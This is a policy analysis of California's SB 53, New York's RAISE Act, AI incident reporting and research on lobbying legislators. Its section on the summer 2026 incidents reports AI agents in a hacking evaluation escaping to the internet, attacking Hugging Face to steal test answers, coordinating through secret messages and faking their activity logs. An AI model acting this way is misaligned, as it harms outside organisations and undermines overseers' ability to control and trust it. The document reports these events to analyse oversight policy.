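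Campaigns can also scare politicians away from the issue. Groups on both sides spent heavily on Bores's 2026 race for Congress, and he lost in the Democratic primary. Leicht says fights like this have led congressional leaders to advise members to take no position on AI. That makes it harder to find a Republican and a Democrat to sponsor the same bill.

But quiet work can pass only measures that neither party finds worth attacking, a limit Leicht described in 2025. A bigger budget for CAISI or better protection for whistleblowers might get through that way, but a ban on superintelligence would not.

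## Do modest AI safety laws lead to lower risk?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best test so far of what modest laws can do. Their supporters gave up stronger rules to pass them, and the final laws mostly require AI companies to disclose information. Whether disclosure lowers the risk of a catastrophe depends a lot on the laws' exact wording. Some accounts of the RAISE Act still describe a version that never took effect.

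### What the two laws require

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous year was above $500 million.

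A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, reduces those risks, guards against theft and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

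"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents in which a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced nearly all of it. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions and most of its duties, often word for word. The main differences are these:

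| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
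| Whistleblower protection | Staff whose job is to deal with these risks | None |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add duties without a new law | Almost none | The office can require more reporting and publication |

New York also requires large developers to register with the new office and pay its running costs. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large developers have to pay them. A small company that trained a very large model would have to report an incident, but neither law sets a fine for not reporting it.

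### Three ways a weak law might help

*What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, a 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong, began with the view that neither law would do much on its own. The person who started it suggested three ways the laws might still be worth having.

Modest AI safety laws might be symbolic and help build a coalition. Even a bill that does nothing itself can help the careers of politicians who care about AI safety, and they may pass something better later. The laws might also do some good in themselves. Changes to health insurance rules, for example, gave gay people medical care and would have been worth making even if they had done nothing for gay marriage. Finally, the laws might lay the groundwork for later measures, just as a law against murder achieves little without police or prisons but is necessary for a society that wants to punish murderers.

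One reply argued that modest laws lay the groundwork for tougher ones by establishing that governments should regulate AI from very large training runs and that the rules should address catastrophic risk. If other people later develop good outside audits, these could show whether a model is dangerous, whether it is deceiving its developers and whether it is safe. Legislators could then write tougher rules that depend on the results. The writer had earlier defended SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, for the same reason.

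The three readings are compatible, but testing each takes different evidence. If the laws are useful in themselves, companies should already be behaving differently. If they are groundwork, later laws should reuse their definitions, offices and reports. The coalition reading depends on what happens to the laws' sponsors, and the evidence on that is mixed. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his 2026 race for Congress, but he and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, have since jointly called for AI companies to slow down.

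### Published safety frameworks

A published framework lowers risk only if the company promises something specific and useful, someone outside the company can tell whether it keeps the promise, and breaking the promise would leave the company worse off than keeping it.

SB 53 is weak on the first of these. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a new framework without it, as long as it gives a justification within 30 days.

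ARI called California's SB 53 a good first step but argued against copying it into federal law. It preferred to base federal law on New York's RAISE Act, which then required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Amendments later removed both requirements, so New York now has no minimum standard either.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends the law's lack of standards in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets legislators respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Nobody could confidently list minimum safeguards for models that don't exist yet, but a legislature can require reasonable care without listing every safeguard, as the earlier RAISE Act did.

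SB 53 makes little immediate difference to the leading companies. According to the law's own text, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law makes it harder for them to stop, and makes it illegal to ignore what they have published. It may matter more for companies that were doing less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2025 review in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism.

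#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of the duty to follow a published framework came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached that level of risk and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

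OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards applied only in narrower circumstances.

The dispute slightly strengthens the case for the law. Because of SB 53, the Midas Project could allege that OpenAI had broken a law that carries a civil penalty, rather than only a promise. But a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely, then explain what it meant when it releases a model. Outsiders who have only the published documents can't reliably check which safeguards were running. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, still said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

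The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $192 million a week. If the tests it had promised would delay a launch by a week, and the delay would cost just 1 percent of that week's revenue, running them would cost $1.9 million, nearly twice the maximum fine for a single violation. If it skipped the tests, it would pay the fine only if the attorney general found out, sued and won. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, which would narrow the gap. Still, fear of bad publicity probably does more to make companies comply than fear of the fine.

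#### What outside audits would add

An auditor with access to a company's records could have settled the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, but SB 53 only requires companies to say how they use outside evaluators. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and so to catch only fairly blatant cases. It quotes the state's expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which warned that transparency alone was not enough because tobacco companies had distorted what the public knew despite the available evidence.

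According to CSIS, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to include a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. New York's original bill also included the duty, which met fierce opposition and was removed. Illinois kept it in SB 315, a similar law its legislature approved in 2026.

An audit rule would also have to specify what auditors may see. In summer 2026, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate a hack by its AI agents. They could look at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular weeks earlier. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. If an audit law let the company set the terms, a paid auditor might accept similar limits.

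### The incidents of summer 2026

That hack was also the first serious test of incident reporting. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

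Mission Local reports that the agents found a software flaw, used it to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

This is close to what supporters of SB 53 had warned about. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

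- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

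A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only as deception. This one arguably did, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test was supposed to measure hacking, not deception. But the investigators published their report later in August, after Snow had spoken, and someone would still have had to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company with 15 days to decide whether to report could easily have concluded that it didn't need to.

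The state had one other way to find out, because SB 53 required OpenAI to send it regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them mentioned the agents.

Most officials seem to have learned about the hack the same way everyone else did. In August, a group of state attorneys general promised "decisive action" in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which based its account of the hack on "public reporting". California's attorney general also announced an investigation. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

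#### The same hack under European law

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. A voluntary code that accompanies the law gives more precise deadlines, which CSIS lists as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A cybersecurity breach can therefore count as a serious incident even if no one is killed or injured.

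OpenAI did report the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. The European rules thus produced a report where California's didn't, probably mainly because the two define an incident differently. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) agree that the hack was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no report on an incident in May in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The independent security researchers who revealed the incident said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the more serious claim. OpenAI hadn't reported the German website either. Euractiv suggests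 that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which the Act allows because it doesn't say clearly how serious an incident has to be.

European regulators at least followed up. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August, asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen saying the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

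Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. If it does, companies could be fined more than in California. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine for breaking the Act's reporting rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

None of this proves that incident reports make AI safer. In September OpenAI announced a new internal system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models sooner, which is the kind of change a reporting law should cause. But journalists, OpenAI's own staff and several governments were already pressing the company, so the European reporting duty may have had little to do with the change.

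#### A better reporting rule

California was early to require incident reporting. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But California set the threshold too high, so its law doesn't cover most near misses. If officials hear only about disasters, they can't spot an error that several companies are making before it kills someone.

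OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has now proposed a fix. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. These would include a model's attempts to get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover agents that take over a public website to talk to each other, since they could do so without exposing confidential information.

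An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might also want stricter rules because they would hold back its competitors. This is possible, but SB 53 already exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, so the effect on smaller competitors depends largely on whether the amendment keeps that exemption.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can make up for some of these gaps, since an employee may know about a danger that no published document mentions. Under SB 53, a protected employee can warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. An employee who is punished and sues needs to show only that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel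 for warnings and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

But SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff who deal with these risks, as Winter and Bullock pointed out. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing the protection. An older California law still protects other employees who report that their company has broken a law, including SB 53. But an engineer outside the safety team who saw OpenAI's agents on the internet in July would have had no breach of SB 53's reporting rule to report, because the state thinks the rule didn't cover the hack.

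Extending whistleblower protections to every employee and contractor would easily fix this. New York instead dropped these protections from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

### What the laws are worth as groundwork

SB 53's direct effect in its first year looks small. It gave critics a legal argument against OpenAI over one model, but it didn't lead to a report on the most serious known incident. The RAISE Act has had no direct effect yet because it isn't in force. If the two laws are worth much, it is probably because they affect the chances of a stronger law.

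Suppose a modest law lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A stronger law, with audits and minimum standards, would lower it by 1 point, and passing the modest law first makes the stronger one 5 percentage points more likely to pass. These numbers are invented. The modest law is then worth

0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06 points

Most of that comes from the later law. But if the modest law makes the stronger one 5 points less likely, the result is

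0.01 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.04 points

and the world would be safer without it. A fall of just one point in the stronger law's chances is enough to cancel the direct benefit. Someone who can't tell which of the two cases is true should support the modest law if they think the chance that it helps is above 40 percent, since 0.4 × 0.06 equals 0.6 × 0.04.

#### Reasons to think the laws help

The simplest reason is that it is easier for a legislature to amend a law than to write one. California law already defines a frontier model and a critical safety incident, so legislators need to change only a few sentences to fix the Hugging Face problem. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The argument in August was about where to set the threshold, not whether AI companies should have to report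 anything.

The laws also give state offices ways to learn about AI. According to the forum summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, California's Office of Emergency Services suddenly became an important governing body for advanced AI. New York's office will be able to demand more information from companies without a new law, though it can't impose safety standards.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue that a California law passed now should mainly produce evidence for later ones, much as Winter and Bullock argued for federal law. Brookings similarly describes disclosure as a source of the information that future AI policy will need. Singer's group isn't neutral, because one member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state report that recommended this approach. But they acknowledge that SB 53 isn't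 enough, and they want stronger outside evaluation, better information on serious incidents and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

Other states have built on the same design. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws of this kind. The Illinois law includes the audits that California dropped, so it looks like the stronger law that modest laws are supposed to lay the groundwork for. But Illinois might have passed the audits without California's example, since ARI noted soon after SB 53 passed that Illinois legislators had already introduced a bill with audits.

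#### Reasons to think they hurt

Teles and Schmitt warn that incremental laws let politicians feel they have done enough, and their warning may apply here. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the vetoed SB 1047 after the hack, a spokesperson complained that the question ignored SB 53, which Newsom had signed since the veto. The spokesperson also said that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated, so the office hadn't ruled out a stronger law. Newsom himself had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI.

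New York offers a more worrying example. In October 2025 the policy tracking firm MultiState (2025) predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would make it politically easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, and might bring the two laws closer together. Hochul did sign, but the final version has California's disclosure duties in place of the original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 53 may have helped New York pass a law but made that law weaker. The final RAISE Act still goes further than SB 53 in some ways, with faster reporting, higher fines and a more powerful office.

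Wiener now thinks California should have passed the stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both may be right, but Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 by the time Wiener wrote SB 53. For legislators in 2025, the alternative to SB 53 was probably another veto or no bill.

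The CSIS comparison of state bills supports this. The most demanding versions failed, and the ones close to existing industry practice became law. If strong laws had little chance of passing anyway, a modest law is unlikely to have displaced one.

#### Why Congress is different

The biggest danger is that Congress turns SB 53 into a national ceiling. California can correct a bad threshold in its next session, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year. Congress is much slower. Like Winter and Bullock, ARI wants an agency to decide which models a federal law covers. It also wants the agency to be able to change which incidents companies must report, and it wants officials to have the power to act in an emergency.

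Thresholds do go out of date, or turn out to cover less than people expected. CSIS found only three models above SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold in Epoch AI's data for May 2026, and about fifteen more above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. The true number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, because companies seldom publish these figures. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the law covers a given model.

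As long as states can keep amending their laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more likely to help a stronger law pass than to prevent one. The chance that they help seems well above the 40 percent that the example requires. The main reasons are Illinois and the reaction to SB 53's failure to cover the summer's incidents, which included complaints that the law was too weak but also calls to strengthen it, even from OpenAI. A federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode the states would be a much worse bet, because it would keep the small direct benefit but end the state experiments that provide most of the value.

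From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. If the first incident summary is nearly empty after a year in which AI agents broke into several companies, legislators will have a good reason to lower the threshold for reporting incidents, but they will still lack much of the evidence that SB 53 was supposed to provide.

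## Do briefings and lobbying change what lawmakers do?

A legislator who agrees to meet a safety group may already have agreed with it, so the number of meetings is weak evidence of the group's influence. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators to contact. The legislators they don't contact then show roughly what the others would have done without being contacted.

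### Emails about AI policy

One of these experiments was about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator got one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also differed in theme, with some about technological competition and others about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

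The study measured engagement, meaning that someone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the plain email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The theme made no difference to engagement, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases, so they may be small in absolute terms. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of offices had responded to the plain email, a 34 percent increase would make it 6.7 percent, or 17 more offices for every 1,000 emails. Even an increase that small is worth having, because emails cost almost nothing.

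Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, and so did states that had done little about AI. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a summary for general readers, points out that, as a result, the legislatures with few staff, which most need information, are the hardest to reach.

The summary also calls the stories "persuasive", which is too strong. A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to see more. The experiment didn't measure what legislators thought afterwards, or whether they sponsored or voted for anything.

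The result is also old for this subject, since the emails went out a year before ChatGPT. Neither of their themes was catastrophic risk. AI policy looked bipartisan then, and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies to examine whether that would last. The number of federal lobbyists working on AI has more than doubled since 2020, and if the states have seen anything similar, an email about AI now has far more competition for legislators' attention.

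Research on other subjects suggests that emails to lawmakers can sometimes do better with stories than with facts alone. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on drug addiction policy, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. But the researchers wrote only to legislators who had already championed the subject, so the trials provide little evidence about how to interest other legislators.

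### Who gets a meeting

Advocates usually want a meeting, preferably with someone senior. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* tested whether donors find it easier to get one. In summer 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet local supporters of a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters were campaign donors. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. It told the rest only that they were constituents.

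Visitors got a meeting with the member or the chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time when the office knew they were donors (about 8 of 64 offices), compared with 2.4 percent for constituents (about 3 of 127). These counts are small, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence that donors met more members in person is weaker, because chance alone would produce a difference that large 7 percent of the time.

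Donors were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting of any kind. Offices granted meetings to 52 percent of the donor groups and 57 percent of the constituent groups, mostly with junior staff. So we learn little from a safety group's total number of meetings unless the group also reports who attended. CAIP's 406 meetings with congressional offices, for example, could have been mostly with chiefs of staff or mostly with assistants.

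The experiment couldn't show whether better access changed what representatives did. The House never voted on the bill, and only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study. The two groups cosponsored at the same rate, and several of the cosponsors had never answered the request for a meeting.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But officials are legally required to answer records requests, so the result may not apply to meetings with members of Congress, who can refuse them for any reason.

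### Lobbying for bills that already exist

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran the best test of whether a briefing changes a legislator's position, in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They conducted four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, with three lobbyists working on real bills, and found no evidence that the lobbyists won any support.

In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who had once interned in a Southern legislature lobbied for 16 bills to help veterans. Camp and colleagues assigned him 24 legislators at random, with four of the bills to explain to each. He met 22 of them in their offices. The legislators assigned to him later cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he was supposed to explain, compared with 16.3 percent for legislators whom nobody briefed.

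The comparison group shows that, without any briefings, the legislators on his list would probably have cosponsored his bills about 16 times. Without that comparison, his year would have looked excellent in an annual report for donors. He could truthfully have written that he briefed 22 legislators, that the legislators on his list cosponsored his bills 13 times, and that nine of the 16 bills became law.

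Other legislators, who got the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff, cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than a lobbyist. This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. By chance, the staffer's share of the briefings included more on two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduces the gain from about 10 percentage points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. Better support comes from Zelizer's experiment with the same staffer a year earlier, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

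The adjusted estimate for the veteran is a loss of 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so a gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely. A smaller gain is still possible and could matter to a bill that is a few cosponsors short.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state and are less informative. In 2016 and 2017, a college's lobbyist asked almost every legislator to tweet support for two education programmes and sent each a one-page research report on only one of them. In 2016, the programme with the report got three endorsements and the other got six. In 2017, they got five and seven. Because all these legislators were asked to tweet, the two experiments test only whether the report helped. In 2018, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators and left out 100 others, but nobody in either group tweeted.

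#### What kind of lobbying might work

All these bills already existed when the lobbying began. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when lawmakers are setting the agenda, drafting a bill or amending it in committee. CAIP's best claim to influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The null results come from a later stage, so they don't contradict that claim, but they do count against trying to win over many legislators by explaining a finished bill to each of them.

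Camp and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists won over legislative staff at dinner but not in meetings at the capitol building, and the successful lobbying raised public support from the staffers' legislators by 12 percentage points. Neither experiment showed that expertise alone reliably changed what legislators did.

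This weakens the case that lawmakers will act once someone explains AI risk clearly. But legislators may have needed less explanation of veterans' benefits and student aid than of advanced AI. Information is probably more useful to people who have almost none, as Schiff and Schiff's results from states with little AI experience also suggest.

Information may also spread from one legislator to another. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research on legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects, apparently because the allies now saw them as better informed. If this happens with AI, briefing a few members of the right committee could also affect the votes of colleagues who weren't briefed. This spread would make briefings harder to evaluate, because legislators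 in the comparison group would hear some of the same information from colleagues.

### When officials act on research

Research changed policy in an experiment with Brazilian mayors. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for mayors. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute talk about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The talk covered trials from several countries in which the letters had increased payment. Another 937 mayors at the convention got no invitation.

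Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended the talk. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the comparison group, 32 percent of municipalities were, and attending the talk raised that share by 10 percentage points.

The 10 points apply to mayors who attended. The effect of an invitation is smaller, because most of the invited mayors stayed away:

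0.379 × 10 = 3.8 percentage points

For 881 invitations, that is about 33 more municipalities sending the letters, which is a lot for one short talk. A safety group predicting the result of inviting legislators to a briefing should use a figure like the 3.8 percentage points, the effect of being invited, because it can't make anyone attend.

In a separate experiment on beliefs, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to give up prizes worth about $36 on average to see the results. After reading them, about three quarters changed their estimates of how well the programmes worked, and they gave more weight to larger studies.

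These results show that politicians can be curious about evidence and willing to use it. But a Brazilian mayor can start sending letters without winning a vote, and the letters are cheap, bring in money and have no industry lobbying against them. Most contested AI safety policies have none of these advantages. The mayors also heard about trials that had measured whether the letters worked, while advocates have no trial to show legislators that incident reporting prevents AI catastrophes.

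The closest equivalents in AI policy are probably small decisions that one official can make alone, such as a minister asking a testing institute to look at a new risk. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a briefing would produce a law on audits, which would need hundreds of votes and face opposition from some AI companies.

### What happens across many issues

Experiments cover a few bills each, so they can't show how often lobbying succeeds in general. The best-known attempt to find out is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They chose 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists in Washington were working on, interviewed people on all sides, and followed each issue for about four years. Policy didn't change at all on about 60 percent of the issues.

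The side with more money did only slightly better than the other. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that wealthy interests already helped shape existing policy in earlier fights, so spending more now changes little. Most issues also had rich and poor groups on the same side.

AI safety groups spend far less than AI companies, but the weak link between money and success suggests that they can still succeed. In Congress, the advantage of the status quo usually helps opponents of AI regulation, because they want no new law. It helps safety groups when Congress considers overriding state AI laws, because they then only have to stop a bill.

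A weak correlation doesn't prove that money has little effect, though. Groups may spend most on the fights they expect to lose, which would make their spending look useless even if it helped. Kalla and Broockman make the same point about campaign donations. If donors give mainly to legislators whose support is in doubt, and the money wins some of them over, the legislators who received it may still appear no more supportive than the rest.

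Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that many studies look at how lobbying affects individual legislators, but few look at how it affects what happens to a bill. One reason is that hardly any legislatures publish which groups lobbied on which bill. Butler and Miller used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where groups' positions on bills are available.

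Votes in Congress are easier to study. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a working paper on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, estimates that lobbying has a modest effect on how members vote. It also finds that conservative groups tend to lobby members from conservative districts, who would often have voted their way without any lobbying. The estimate relies on a statistical model and uses campaign donations as a stand-in for contact with lobbyists, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

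### ControlAI's count of briefings

ControlAI has published more detailed figures on its meetings than most safety groups. In Britain its staff ask the lawmakers they brief to sign a short statement. The numbers have grown quickly:

| Date | Briefings | UK lawmakers who had signed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 60 meetings in the UK | About 20 |
| January 2026 | Over 200 lawmakers in all countries | Over 110 |
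| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries, plus over 90 US congressional offices | Over 110 |
| May 2026 | Over 160 meetings in the UK | 125 |

The figures for January and March come from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The May figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft, which they call a potential conflict of interest.

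About 48.5 percent of the UK lawmakers who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, meetings would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come by email or before a meeting. lgonza attributes 5 to 10 of these to the more than 10,000 emails sent by members of the public.

According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator worldwide had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign. Almost none of the 125 lawmakers would have signed such a statement if nobody had written one and asked them to, so the campaign as a whole clearly produced the signatures. It is much less clear how many signatures depended on the briefings, because some lawmakers signed without one after simply being asked.

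Lawmakers who accept a meeting with an unknown group are also likely to be more interested in AI than those who ignore the email. To measure the briefing's effect, ControlAI would have to compare the lawmakers it briefed with equally interested lawmakers who got only the statement and a request to sign it. If 30 percent of the unbriefed group signed, the briefing would be responsible for about 18.5 of the 48.5 percentage points.

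#### How much a signature means

The statement asks for less than ControlAI wants. It mentions the warnings about extinction, says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban. The promise was in Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

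Supporters can also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is leading the campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat. She told Fortune that success for her would include heavy investment in Britain's own AI capabilities (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Such investment is compatible with banning superintelligence, but a government could fund British AI companies, do little else, and claim to have met half of her request.

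Supporters' actions after signing are a better sign of commitment. ControlAI says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it chose to raise awareness first and discuss specific policies later. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and eleven other MPs added their names. About 46 of the campaign's signatories in May were MPs, so even if all 12 of the amendment's backers were among them, only about one in four had backed it. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early June, according to the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

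In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, went further than the original statement and asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This is the best evidence so far for ControlAI's plan to lead lawmakers from easy public actions to harder ones. In May, 93 members of the Westminster parliament had signed the milder statement, so a large share of them may have been willing to back the ban. But the government said it didn't support the bill, which ControlAI had drafted and Sobel had introduced. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little debating time and usually lack the government's support.

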